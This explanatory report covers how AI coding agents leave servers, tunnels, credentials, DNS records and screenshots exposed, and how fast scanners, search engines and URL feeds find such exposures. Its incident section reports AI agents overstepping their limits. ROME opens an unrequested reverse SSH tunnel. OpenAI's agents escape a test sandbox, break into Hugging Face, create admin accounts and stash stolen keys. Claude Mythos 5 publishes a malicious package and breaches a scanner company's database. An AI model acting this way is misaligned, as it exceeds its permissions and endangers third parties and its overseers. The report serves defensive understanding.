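# How Misconfigurations Created by AI Agents Open Systems to Outside Attackers

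## What an AI agent can leave open, and who can use it

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, changing cloud settings, installing software or publishing code. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor do this on developers' laptops and on rented servers, often without a person approving each step. In the process, they sometimes make a machine, an account or a web address reachable by outsiders. The harm depends on how often this happens, how quickly outsiders find the opening, and whether it gives them access to anything useful.

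A developer might ask an agent for a web page and a link to show a colleague. The agent writes the page and starts a web server that accepts connections from any network the machine is on. To give the page a public address, it also opens a tunnel, a connection that carries traffic past a firewall. After the colleague has looked at the page, the developer closes the window, but the server and the tunnel keep running. The server still serves the whole project folder, including a file with the database password.

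Every machine on a network has an address, and each address has about 65,000 numbered ports, which let many programs share it. A program that waits for connections on a port is called a listening service. It can listen only on the loopback address (127.0.0.1, or "localhost"), which can be reached only from the same machine, or on all interfaces, meaning every network the machine belongs to. A firewall filters connections between networks, usually allowing outgoing ones and blocking those started from outside. An access key is a long string of characters that a program presents to a service, like a password. A domain-name record is an entry in the internet's public directory that links a name such as demo.example.com to an address or to a resource at a hosting company.

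The agent in the example needs only two commands. The first, `python -m http.server`, listens on port 8000 on all interfaces by default and serves the current folder and everything below it, according to the documentation of Python's *http.server*. If the folder has an index page, visitors don't see the list of files, but anyone who requests the password file by name still gets it. The second command, `cloudflared tunnel --url http://localhost:8000`, prints a public address at Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company.

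A side effect here is a change that was neither requested nor needed for the task, or one that outlasted the task. The task needed the tunnel for perhaps ten minutes, so the tunnel became a side effect once the colleague had finished reading. Listening on all interfaces was a side effect from the start, because the tunnel program reaches the server from inside the machine. Adding `--bind 127.0.0.1` would have blocked direct connections from other machines without affecting the tunnel.

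Agents do sometimes leave servers running. In *Cursor occupying ports and not freeing up*, a 2025 bug report, a user of the Cursor editor complained that a web server kept its port after the user had killed the agent's terminal. A reply called this a known issue. In *FastAPI run from agent mode left open*, another user found an agent's server still running after closing the editor. Neither post mentions an outsider gaining access, and both servers may have been reachable only from the user's own machine.

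The security company Elastic traced a case closer to the example, a session on a developer's Mac on 23 July 2026. Command shells running under Claude Code connected a local web app to the internet through free tunnel services, logged in to it over the public address and fetched spending figures. They then installed LaunchAgents, macOS entries that start programs automatically, to keep the app and its tunnels running across logouts and reboots. One of these, a watchdog, ran every 60 seconds. Elastic could not tell from its records whether the user had wanted all this, and it reports no outsider using the tunnels.

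Researchers have begun to treat how long an agent's access lasts as a separate problem. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, lists processes that persist after a task among the risks of coding agents. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a system that grants an agent a permission for a stated purpose and withdraws it when that purpose ends. This blocks new actions, but it seems a person or program would still have to stop a tunnel that is already running.

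### Four kinds of exposure

An exposure is a service, a credential or a name that someone outside the owner's control can reach or claim. Agents can create open services, tunnels, exposed credentials and names that point to nothing. These four differ mostly in what an outsider (anyone other than the agent and its operator) must already have to use them.

To use an open service, an outsider needs a network path to its port and, if the service requires a login, valid credentials. iximiuz Labs' *A Practical Guide to SSH Tunnels* demonstrates the need for a path with a web server that listens only on loopback. A request to the machine's public address fails, while the same request from inside the machine succeeds. Listening on all interfaces removes that barrier, which is why the code checker precli's *http — unrestricted bind* warns about it. Who can then reach the service depends on the machine's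 network. If it runs on a laptop behind a home router, usually only other people on the Wi-Fi can reach it, but if it runs on a cloud server with a public address and a permissive firewall, anyone on the internet can.

An attacker with a leaked credential doesn't need access to the victim's machine. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which analyses five incidents involving coding agents or developer credentials, describes keys that work from anywhere, permit far more than the task requires and last far longer than the task does. Anyone who holds such a key can use it if they know which service it belongs to and nobody has revoked it. An agent can leak an existing credential or create a new one and leave it exposed, for instance by setting up an administrator account with a guessable password. This can happen during ordinary work. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a coding agent needs network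 access to install packages and often holds credentials, and that it can send any credential it can read to any destination.

The risk from a leaked key also depends on who can see it. Anyone can read a key in a public code repository, while a key in a company's private logs is available only to its staff and to anyone who breaks in. Ending the exposure is also harder than stopping a server, and requires revoking the key. Jha and colleagues cite a study of third-party add-ons for agents in which leaked credentials often survived in copies of a repository after the owner had cleaned up the original.

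A dangling record is a domain-name entry that still points to a resource its owner has given up. Suppose an agent sets up demo.example.com for a preview at a hosting company, then deletes the preview but forgets the record. If the hosting company lets any customer take over the freed resource, an outsider can open an account there, claim the resource and publish anything under the victim's domain name. Security researchers call this a subdomain takeover. The outsider needs no password and never touches the victim's machines, but the hosting company can prevent the takeover by making customers prove they control the domain. Cloudflare lets users attach a domain-name record to a long-lived tunnel to their own machine, so a temporary demo can end up with a record that outlasts it.

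Package names can go wrong in a similar way. Language models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and an outsider can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it. Jha and colleagues cite an experiment by Spracklen and colleagues that found average rates of invented packages of at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. Those models are now old, but an agent that installs packages itself removes the person who might have noticed that the name was odd.

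### How tunnels work, and whom they admit

A tunnel works because firewalls usually allow outgoing connections. A program behind the firewall connects to a machine on the internet and keeps the connection open, so traffic from outside can travel back through it. The machine at the far end determines who can send that traffic.

SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote machines, can build such a tunnel, called a reverse tunnel, with one option. In an example from the guide *SSH Tunneling*, the inside machine runs `ssh -R 8080:localhost:80 public.example.com`. This connects it to public.example.com, which then listens on port 8080 and sends whatever arrives there back through the connection to port 80 on the inside machine.

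In OpenSSH, the most widely used version of SSH, the far end of a reverse tunnel listens on its own loopback address by default, according to the OpenBSD manual, so only people and programs already on that machine can use the tunnel. The inside machine can request a wider address through a field defined in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Connection Protocol* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006), but an OpenSSH server with default settings still listens only on loopback. Setting GatewayPorts to `yes` on the far machine opens the port on all of that machine's addresses, while `clientspecified` lets the inside machine choose the address. Someone has to edit the configuration on the far machine and restart its SSH server to make this change, according to Red Hat's *How do I make a reverse tunneled port accessible to other computers*. Any firewall in front of the far machine must also allow traffic to the port.

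A reverse SSH tunnel is useful first to whoever controls its far end. If an agent opens one to its operator's own server, outsiders can't use it unless that server accepts outside connections or one of them breaks into it. If someone unknown controls the far end, that person is the outsider and doesn't need to search for the tunnel. The AI agent ROME opened a reverse SSH tunnel during its training, and it is unclear who controlled the far end.

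With a public tunnel service, a company runs the far end of the tunnel and routinely accepts outside connections. The user gets a web address, and the documentation for Cloudflare's *Quick Tunnels* warns that anyone who has it can reach the local service. An outsider needs that address, which is hard to guess because it contains random words. Scanning the laptop's ports would not reveal it, but it may turn up in a chat, a log or a public code repository. An SSH command alone doesn't show which kind of tunnel an agent has made, because localhost.run, one of the services in the Elastic case, offers its public addresses over SSH.

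Cloudflare's service has an optional email check that requires visitors to type in a one-time code. The check works only in an interactive browser session, so an agent that tests its own link with a command-line request can't pass it and has a practical reason to leave it off. Access ends when the tunnel program stops, and the next tunnel gets a new name, so an address from last week's log usually no longer works. The LaunchAgents that Elastic found undo much of this protection by restarting the tunnel after a logout or reboot, even if a quick tunnel comes back under a different address. SSH tunnels can linger because, as Ylonen and Lonvick write, closing a login session under the standard does not imply that the forwarded connections close with it.

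An outsider who knows the tunnel's address can reach the service behind it but can't necessarily use it. The app in the Elastic case had a login page, so an outsider who learned its address would still have needed a password or a flaw in the app. The web server in the opening example requires no login.

Tunnels have become very easy to open. Cloudflare advertises its quick tunnels as a way to give a coding agent a real endpoint, and offers machine-readable output. Since May 2026, developers who use two of its tools can open a tunnel by pressing "t" while their test server runs (Cloudflare, 2026). Many of these tunnels are surely wanted and short-lived, and we can't infer how many stay open by mistake from how easy they are to open.

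### The agent, its code and its owner

An AI agent's own actions, the software it wrote, or the way a person set it up can leave a system exposed. The evidence later in this report often mixes these three causes, which have different remedies.

The agent itself opened the tunnel in the opening example. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported another case in November in which the agent caused the exposure. A coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables on the machine instead and leaked live passwords.

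Software that an agent wrote can expose data once someone puts it online, even long after the agent has finished. Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 applications that people had built by describing them to an AI in plain language. More than 90% had at least one vulnerability, and the largest category was broken access control, where the application fails to check who may see or change what. They also cite work on infrastructure templates, the files that cloud systems use to build servers and networks. Over 90% of the AI-generated templates could be deployed, but under 10% passed the security checks.

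The way a person sets up an agent can also create risk. According to *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026), an agent on a personal laptop has the same access as its user. People also deliberately give general-purpose agents their email passwords and card numbers. If someone puts an agent's control page on the open internet, the mistake is that person's, and the agent may not have taken any action.

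These distinctions are less clear in real cases. In the Elastic session, shells running under the agent executed the commands, but somebody had started the agent with a flag that skips permission prompts, and may also have asked for the tunnel. The distinctions become even less clear as agents gain autonomy. Jha and colleagues describe six levels, from L0, where the model completes lines of code, to L5, where the agent starts tasks by itself. At L3, the agent runs commands while a person approves the risky ones. At L4, the person sees only the finished result. An L4 agent can write a faulty template and deploy it in the same session, so writing the software and acting on the system are parts of the same event.

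To learn how often agents leave things open by their own actions, a researcher needs records of what agents did across many tasks, including those where nothing went wrong. A survey of exposed control pages measures how people install agents, and an audit of finished apps measures code. The nearest large collection is drawn from issue reports instead of such records. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) started from 16,586 issue reports on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and confirmed 547 safety failures of AI coding tools. It labelled 44 as leaks of secrets and 41 as insecure practices, which mostly concerned the code the agent wrote. One failure can carry several labels.

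These reports cover only problems that users noticed, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without a report. In one case, an agent set up an oversized cloud database and several duplicate services, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. An open port may never produce a bill, so counts based on user reports probably miss a good share of unnoticed exposures, though the size of that share is unknown.

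### From exposure to compromise

For an exposure to end in an attack, someone or something has to create it, an outsider has to find it while it is still open (by scanning addresses, say, or searching public code), and it has to give useful access. For a given agent task the chance is a product:

P(compromise) = P(exposure created) × P(found in time, given that it exists) × P(useful access, given that it is found)

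The conditions in the second and third factors matter a lot because studies tend to measure one link at a time, on different sorts of exposure, and multiplying their results assumes that the exposures are alike. A decoy server left open for weeks without a password should be far easier to find and use than a tunnel with a random name that lasts ten minutes. Using the decoy's figures in the formula for the tunnel will give a result that is much too high.

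Measurements of speed can mislead in a similar way, because they may time any of three events. First contact is when an outsider reaches the exposure, first use is when an outsider tries to use it, and compromise is when an outsider gains control through it. In the opening example, first contact occurs when an automated scanner connects to port 8000 and records a response. First use occurs when someone fetches the password file and tries the password on the database, and compromise occurs if the login succeeds. Days may pass between these events, or the later ones may never happen, so a report that a new server was "hit within minutes" may refer only to the scanner's connection.

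For a dangling DNS record, first contact can be just looking up the name and seeing an error page, while first use is an attempt to claim the resource behind it. The owner of a credential usually can't see first contact, because a stranger who copies a key from a public repository leaves no trace at the service it opens. The owner can therefore usually measure time only from the first attempt to use the key.

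## How outsiders discover something newly exposed

An outsider who knows nothing about the developer, the agent or the project can find the forgotten web server from the opening example by trying port 8000 on every address on the internet. That scan won't find a tunnel with a random name or a key in a code repository. Outsiders have to guess those or come across them in a public log, a feed or a search engine, and how quickly they do so depends on the route.

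### Trying every address

A sweep usually covers one port at a time. The scanner sends a short connection request, called a probe, to each public address, in random order so that no single network receives a burst. Most addresses don't respond. If a service is listening, the machine replies, and a second program then makes a full connection to identify the service.

IPv4, the older and still the main addressing system, has about 3.7 billion usable addresses. Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman (2013), in *ZMap*, presented a free scanner that sends about 1.4 million probes a second from one machine. A single port therefore takes

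3.7 billion addresses ÷ 1.4 million probes per second ≈ 2,640 seconds ≈ 44 minutes

A year later, Adrian, Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *Zippier ZMap*, reached almost 15 million probes a second on a faster connection and cut the sweep to 4.5 minutes.

The main obstacle for scanners is the number of ports. Covering all 65,536 would take about five and a half years at the 2013 speed and nearly seven months at the 2014 speed. Scanners therefore favour ports where they expect to find something, and a service on an obscure port can go undiscovered for far longer than one on port 80, the standard port for websites. If a scanner checks a port once a day, it finds a new service there after half a day on average. Many scanners working independently shorten this delay, which makes it easier to measure from the system being scanned.

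*A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (Kempen, Mok and colleagues, 2026) measured the traffic reaching 336 small machines that the researchers rented from five cloud companies in April 2025 and configured never to answer. Nobody had a reason to contact these machines, yet together they received about 5.7 million packets a day, or roughly 17,000 each. The researchers counted 46 distinct sources per machine per hour, or a new source every 78 seconds. The true interval is probably shorter, because the count seems to include each source only once even if it contacted several machines. That would explain why the figures for individual providers are higher, from 77 at Google to 213 at DigitalOcean.

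Someone might take longer than 78 seconds to find port 8000, because the sources spread their probes over many ports and some were not scanning at all. Cloud companies reuse addresses, so a new machine also receives traffic meant for the previous tenant.

For comparison, Kempen and colleagues monitored two large blocks of unused addresses, one in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Of the 941,000 scanners they identified in all, only 0.6% appeared in both blocks and on the cloud machines. Some of those that visited only the cloud machines tried more than 2,000 ports each. The cloud-only scanners most often targeted ports 443 and 8443, common for encrypted websites and administration pages, but even these appeared in just 0.04% of scans, so the scans were spread almost evenly across ports. Port 8000 ranked fourth among scanners that appeared only in the Dutch block. An outsider who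 scans widely would therefore probably find the example server, provided that it has a public address and no firewall blocks the connection.

A few operations do most of this scanning. *Merit Network Telescope* (2025), a study of two decades of traffic to unused addresses, cites earlier work in which 0.28% of scans produced nearly 80% of the scanning traffic. Some of these operations belong to companies and universities that explain their purpose, but others never disclose it, according to *Aggressive Internet-Wide Scanners* (2023). *Cloud Watching* (Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues, 2023) reports that GreyNoise, a company that identifies scanners, could not classify 78% of the scanning addresses it observed in 2022.

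Sweeping every address doesn't work against IPv6, the newer addressing system, because a standard subnet holds 2^64 addresses. At 15 million probes a second, a scanner would need about 39,000 years to cover one subnet. People still scan IPv6, and three monitors in *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics* (2025) received over a billion unsolicited packets from 2,000 networks over periods of 7 to 16 months. To find a real machine, these scanners need a hint, such as a domain name that leads to it or a predictable pattern in the addresses.

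### Search engines for devices

Most outsiders can use an existing search engine instead of scanning the internet themselves. Shodan (started in 2009) and Censys (2015) scan continuously and keep a searchable index of the services that respond. An outsider types in a product name or a phrase from its login page and gets a list of addresses. How quickly a new service is discovered depends on how soon the engine scans it and how soon afterwards someone runs the right search.

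*Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes how often the Censys engine scans the internet. The engine sends about 26.5 million probes a second. It scans roughly 200 ports across all of IPv4 every day, and 300 ports on known cloud networks at least daily. A slower background scan takes nine months to cover every port. Statistical models predict which addresses are likely to have services on unusual ports, and the scanner tries those early.

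In September 2024, Censys started 100 decoy machines on Google's cloud at staggered times and measured how long its own search engine and Shodan took to connect to them. The median was 5.7 hours for Censys and 60.9 hours for Shodan. Censys's median was only 2.4 hours on port 80 but 66 hours on port 500, where few people would look for a web server. Shodan never found the service on port 500. Censys was comparing itself with a competitor, on a type of network that it scans especially often. The times also cover only the wait for a first connection, so an outsider who relies on search results has to wait for the listing as well.

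Being listed on the search engines Censys or Shodan seems to attract attacks. Izhikevich and colleagues put decoy services on Stanford University addresses that had hosted nothing for at least four years. They blocked both engines from eight addresses and, on each of 18 others, let only one engine find one service. Web servers that Censys could list received about four times as much malicious traffic per hour as unlisted ones. SSH servers that Shodan could list received 2.8 times as much as their unlisted counterparts. Each comparison rests on only three listed addresses, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

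The same experiment included seven addresses that the engines had listed in the past but could no longer reach. Their web servers drew 7.3 times as much malicious traffic as the unlisted ones, more than any of the newly listed servers. An agent that rents a cloud server may therefore receive an address that is already on somebody's list of targets.

Moving a service to another port offers little protection. In *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2024) monitored four device search engines for a year with 28 decoys. They identified the engines' scanners by running services that include a visitor's address in their replies, so an engine that published a reply also published its scanner's address. They collected 1,407 scanner addresses this way and found that the engines also test ports next to a service's default. For example, the engines look for Microsoft's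 remote desktop, which uses port 3389 by default, on ports 3388 to 3390. Blocking the scanners didn't work well either, because one engine, FOFA, typically changed its addresses every three months.

Wu and colleagues also found that the engines can display a server's data as well as its open ports. Shodan displayed data entries from 68,543 servers running Redis, a database program that people often leave without a password. An outsider can read such entries on Shodan without connecting to the victim's machine, so the owner's logs would show a visit from the search engine but nothing from the outsider.

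### Public records of new code and new websites

Some systems publish a notice whenever something new appears. GitHub, for example, adds an entry to a public feed when someone uploads changes to a public repository. A program can check the feed continuously, fetch the changed files and search them for access keys. Many keys begin with a fixed prefix, which makes them easy to recognise. The time to discovery depends on the lag in the feed and the interval between checks, so it could plausibly be minutes or less. Experiments with planted keys measure the time until someone first tries to use a key, which happens after discovery.

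New websites leave a similar record. To serve pages over an encrypted connection, a site needs a certificate, a signed file that ties its name to its encryption key. After a company called DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google's domains in 2011, browser makers pushed for public logs of every certificate, a system called Certificate Transparency. Google's Chrome has required logging for all new certificates since 2018. If an agent gets a certificate for demo.example.com, that name appears in a public log at once. Anyone following the log can look up the address behind the name and connect.

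*The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) measured how quickly outsiders found 11 random domain names that were revealed only through certificates. The first lookup of each name came between 73 seconds and about three minutes after the name appeared in a certificate log. The first web connection took roughly one to two hours for nine names and more than a week for the other two. One visitor tried 30 ports. Each name also had its own IPv6 address, and no outsider connected to any of those addresses during the month-long test.

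By the winter of 2021–22, visitors were arriving sooner. For *Uninvited Guests*, Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis created 4,657 certificates over ten weeks for domain names nobody could have guessed. The first web request came 5.9 minutes after registration on average, and after 12 seconds in the fastest case. Requests came from 31,898 IP addresses. Fewer than 2% of these also belonged to bots that targeted the machines by IP address, so a blocklist of ordinary scanners would have missed nearly all of them.

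Many of these visitors were probably harmless. The largest group visited only names containing trademarks such as PayPal, which suggests that security companies were looking for phishing sites. But Kondracki and colleagues also traced 105 malicious campaigns. Some bots requested login pages or `.git/HEAD`, which is publicly readable only if a site has accidentally published its code history. Serving a project folder with `python -m http.server` would expose that file if the project used Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code.

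A temporary tunnel doesn't always leave such a trace. If a company covers all the names under its domain with one wildcard certificate, the log shows only a pattern such as *.example.com, and an outsider has to find the individual tunnel's name some other way.

### Guessing names

Outsiders can find exposed cloud storage by guessing its name. Amazon's customers keep files in named containers called buckets, and anyone who knows the name of a public bucket can open it. There is no public list of names. *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024), an article published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes an experiment in which researchers at two University of California campuses created over 100 public buckets to test how outsiders find them. Some had random names, such as q81osr2ba5wnid4g, and the researchers leaked links to some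 of these. Others had names built from company names or popular terms, and the researchers did not share links to them.

Visitors got into the buckets by guessing their exact names, not through the leaked links. Buckets named after companies attracted the most activity. Visits came from 6,567 IP addresses. Over 700 of these were used to try to download a file, and over 100 to upload at least one. The most downloaded file, with 160 downloads, was a fake client list containing names, home addresses and social security numbers. Only two of the uploaded files contained a warning that the bucket was public.

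In a second round, the researchers named buckets after Fortune 500 companies and added a document with a login for a decoy server. The document made clear that the server belonged to a third party. Over six months, visitors from 182 addresses downloaded the document, and eight actors made more than 3,000 login attempts in total. One tried the login three minutes after finding the bucket. Three others tried all 1,000 possible endings of an incomplete password, which is unlikely to have been innocent curiosity. The article does not report how soon anyone first visited a new bucket.

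A 16-character name made of lowercase letters and digits has 36^16, or about 8 × 10^24, possible values. At a million guesses a second, trying them all would take around 250 billion years. Names that a person or an agent would naturally choose are much easier to guess, and one like demo.example.com would be tried early. The 2018 certificate study used names from the logs to construct likely new ones and confirmed that 18.8 million of them existed. Only 1.1 million of these were in a public list of known names.

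Tunnel addresses made of random words lie somewhere in between. They may be safe from an outsider looking for one particular developer, but not from one who will accept any open tunnel. Suppose a service picks four words from a list of 2,000, which gives 16 trillion combinations. An outsider trying 1,000 a second would need about 500 years to cover them all. But if customers have 100,000 tunnels open at once, one guess in 160 million finds an open tunnel, which takes less than two days on average at the same speed. These numbers are invented for illustration, and a service can slow guessing down by limiting failed requests.

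### How secret links leak

A random address protects a service only while it stays private, and ordinary security software can publish it. URL scanners are websites that open a submitted link, check it for phishing or malware and store a report. Several publish a feed of the links they have checked. If the developer in the example emails the tunnel's address to a colleague, the colleague's mail filter may automatically submit it to one of these scanners. Anyone who follows the feed can then open the tunnel.

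PortSwigger's *Public listings have made sensitive data searchable due to misconfigured third-party services* reported that the company Positive Security had found private links to password resets, document-signing requests and meeting invitations on the scanner urlscan.io. Misconfigured security tools had probably submitted links from emails as public scans.

Mustafa, Rautenstrauch and colleagues, in *LEAKYLINKS*, have since measured the leak more systematically. Of the 20 scanning services they examined, six publish full links and have feeds that are not mostly malicious links. Over three weeks, they collected about 2.3 million links and identified 4,417 that opened sensitive personal information. *The Silent Spill* (2026) counted 12,331 potential exposures among 6.1 million links from five public sources. Both counts are about 0.2% of the links collected, though the studies defined exposure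 differently. Mustafa and colleagues searched for personal information, so their count would leave out an agent's open preview page that contained none.

The researchers also submitted decoy links to the six services. After discarding the first visit to each link, which probably came from the scanner itself, they counted 2,710 visits from 1,081 addresses. Links with a plain path such as `/news/` drew 715 visits and links with a long random identifier in the path drew 702, so a random path made little difference once a link was in a feed.

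The visitors' intentions are less clear. "We cannot prove malicious intent," Mustafa says in Theobald (2026), *When Security Becomes a Risk Factor*. About 38% of the visits came from addresses that a threat-intelligence service had flagged as suspicious, and a few visitors requested files that the page never mentioned, such as `/.aws/config`. Nobody tried the fake Amazon keys on the page, but that may not mean much, because the researchers admit that a person would have recognised the page as a decoy immediately.

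The location of the leak probably explains why this differs from the bucket experiment, where leaked links did not bring the visitors. A URL scanner's feed steadily delivers new links to any program that reads it, whereas a link in a code repository or on a text-sharing site is one string among millions. The feeds' operators can also help reduce the problem. Mustafa and colleagues reported their early findings to Cloudflare, which runs one of the six services, and the share of links with more than a bare domain name later fell from about 20% to under 2%. They believe the drop is connected to their report.

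Outsiders can also find exposed pages through web search engines, by searching for words that appear on them, such as the title of a file listing. Search engines' crawlers mostly follow links from one page to the next, so a preview address in a public bug report or forum post can end up in search results. A page that nobody links to may stay out of the index, but this is not guaranteed. Some of the visitors that Kondracki and colleagues recorded after logging certificates identified themselves as Googlebot, Google's crawler, although that label is easy to fake. Old copies of pages can also expose secrets. Mustafa and colleagues cite an investigation that found about 12,000 working secrets in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

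The table gives rough delays until an outsider first makes contact or could first see the exposure, not until compromise. The inferred entries are estimates based on how each route works and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

| Exposure | Main discovery route | Order of magnitude of delay | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any public cloud address | Address sweeps | About a minute to the first packet on any port | Inferred from the hourly count of sources by Kempen and colleagues |
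| Service on a common port | Sweeps by device search engines | Hours for Censys, days for Shodan | Measured by Censys, 2024 |
| Service on an unusual port | Background scans and predictions | Days to months | Measured for port 500 (66 hours), otherwise inferred |
| Website with its own certificate | Certificate logs | Minutes | Measured by Kondracki and colleagues, 2021–22 |
| Key in a public GitHub repository | Public event feed | Minutes or less | Inferred |
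| Public bucket named after a company | Guessing the name | Days | Inferred |
| Tunnel or private link with a random address | URL scanner feeds | Minutes to hours after publication, perhaps never without a leak | Inferred |
| Page that another site links to | Web search engines | Days to weeks | Inferred |
| Dangling record | Certificate logs and guesses at common names | Days or longer | Inferred |

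## Incidents in which agents created tunnels, credentials or public services

In a few published incidents, agents have left something that scanners and certificate-log watchers could find. Most of these reports come from AI companies investigating their own models. The important questions about each incident are what the agent made, whether its task required it, who could reach it, how long it stayed in place, who noticed it, and whether an outsider used it. The last question usually has the least evidence.

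### The tunnel ROME opened during training

ROME is an open-source AI agent from a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by its developers, describes an incident during reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks many times and a scoring program rewards success. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

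The developers first suspected a misconfiguration or a break-in, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. When the developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their own logs, they found that the strange traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In one instance, the agent had opened and used a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an external IP address. The agent had not been prompted to open a tunnel and did not need one for its tasks.

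The developers don't say how long the tunnel stayed up or who controlled the machine at the far end, so it is unclear who could have come in through it. This is a guess, but a public tunnel service is perhaps a little more likely than a private server, because an agent in training would not normally have a login for one, and some tunnel services accept SSH connections without registration.

The developers report no one entering through the tunnel, but they warn that such a tunnel "can effectively neutralize ingress filtering", meaning it can defeat a firewall's rules on incoming connections. Press reports that call the tunnel a "backdoor" go further than the source, since a backdoor is a hidden entrance that somebody intends to use.

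### What OpenAI's agents left open

During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI also describes several things the agents left accessible to others.

On 19 July, agents created public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud environment. A load balancer is an entry point that accepts traffic and passes it to the machines behind it. OpenAI says these potentially exposed a limited part of its internal research infrastructure to the internet. The tests had no evident need for them. A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity the same day, and on 20 July responders stopped the tests and blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers, so the load balancers were probably up for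 about a day. If they accepted connections on a common port, scanners very likely found them in that time, since the search engine Censys took a median of 5.7 hours to reach its decoys. Even then, an outsider might have found only a login page or nothing useful.

Agents also put stolen material in public places, where agents in other test runs could collect it. It included passwords and keys for Hugging Face's live systems, which agents in other runs later downloaded and decrypted. In one run, an agent split a private 16 MB archive into five encrypted parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. An outsider would have needed the decryption key to read these files. But another agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one, and OpenAI mentions no encryption in that case.

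The agents controlled machines inside Hugging Face through a dataset that was public at the time. They posted commands there, and the machines uploaded their results, including temporary cloud credentials and some database contents. Agents in a separate run read four of these result files without accessing the machines that had produced them, so anyone who found the dataset could presumably have done the same. Sending the machines new commands should have been harder, because changing a public dataset requires an authorised account. Someone who obtained such an account could have hijacked the command channel, as has happened with ordinary malware.

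In one instance, agents stored key material, and code for using it, in a cache that required no login to read. On 19 July, other agents, running on a different internal model, found this material and used it to regain administrator access. If it included the key that the first agents took on 13 July, that key had been exposed for about six days. The second group were not outsiders in the sense used here, because they belonged to the same company and were already running inside its research environment. However, they had no part in creating the exposure, and they recognised how the material could be used.

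The agents also created accounts, some of which lasted longer. On 26 June, before the Hugging Face break-in, they created two administrator accounts on the internal service that stores software packages. Responders found evidence of an unauthorised account nine days later, on 5 July, while investigating an outage caused by the agents' heavy use of the service. Agents had created more accounts by 20 July, when responders removed 22 of them.

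OpenAI's account of the incident describes no human outsider using any of this. That is weak evidence that no outsider downloaded the files on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face would hold the download records, and a person who copied a file would have had no reason to touch OpenAI's systems.

The agents took advantage of credentials that others had exposed. At 18:14 UTC on 9 July, they found login details for an account at another company in a public archive of pasted text, and within 45 minutes they were using them to upload files. The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face keys in a public dataset. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that an agent had leaked any of these credentials.

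### The package a Claude model published

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reported three of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In one, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a practice target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

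A document in the exercise told employees of a fictional company to install a package that did not exist on PyPI. The model registered the name and uploaded malicious code under it, expecting the company's systems to install it. Outsiders can do the same with package names that language models invent.

It is unclear whether the task required the package. In its September assessment, Anthropic is unsure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution, but finds it plausible. The model built the package deliberately to complete its assignment, so the package is less of a "side effect" than ROME's tunnel. It could still easily have outlasted the exercise. The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package, and PyPI's own security systems removed the first one.

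The package had been public for about an hour. In that time, 15 systems outside Anthropic installed it, and Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that routinely download new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to get into the company's live database. Here the agent broke into an outsider's system, which is the reverse of a stranger finding a forgotten tunnel. The episode still shows how quickly outsiders can find a new package and run its code, although attackers may be slower or faster than these companies' automated scanners.

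Anthropic learned of the package only on 24 July, through a review it started because of OpenAI's disclosure. The three incidents affected three organisations. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

### Leaks during ordinary coding work

ROME was still in training, and OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models without the full safeguards of their released products. Agents also create exposures during everyday coding, usually for more ordinary reasons.

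Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reported a case that security researchers at Glow Labs named PixelLeak. Developers often ask a coding agent to prove that it has fixed an interface problem in an app, and a screenshot is the obvious proof. GitHub accepts image uploads for a code review only through the browser, but coding agents work from the command line, so some agents posted their screenshots in public repositories instead. Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in more than 900 repositories.

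Only the reviewers needed to see the pictures, so the side effect here is that the agent put them in a public place. Glow Labs reproduced this with Claude Code, using the model Opus 5 and a test version of the game Minesweeper. The agent couldn't attach images from the private repository, reasoned that they had to be hosted somewhere else, and created a new public repository for them. Markovic doesn't say how many trials were run, so the test shows that a current agent will do this, but not how often.

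At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent checking a fix to a billing screen published images of a utility company's billing records. It put them in a repository it had created under the developer's personal GitHub account, which the manufacturer's security team was not monitoring. The images were still online when Glow Labs contacted the company. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames, which helps explain why it took an outside researcher to find them.

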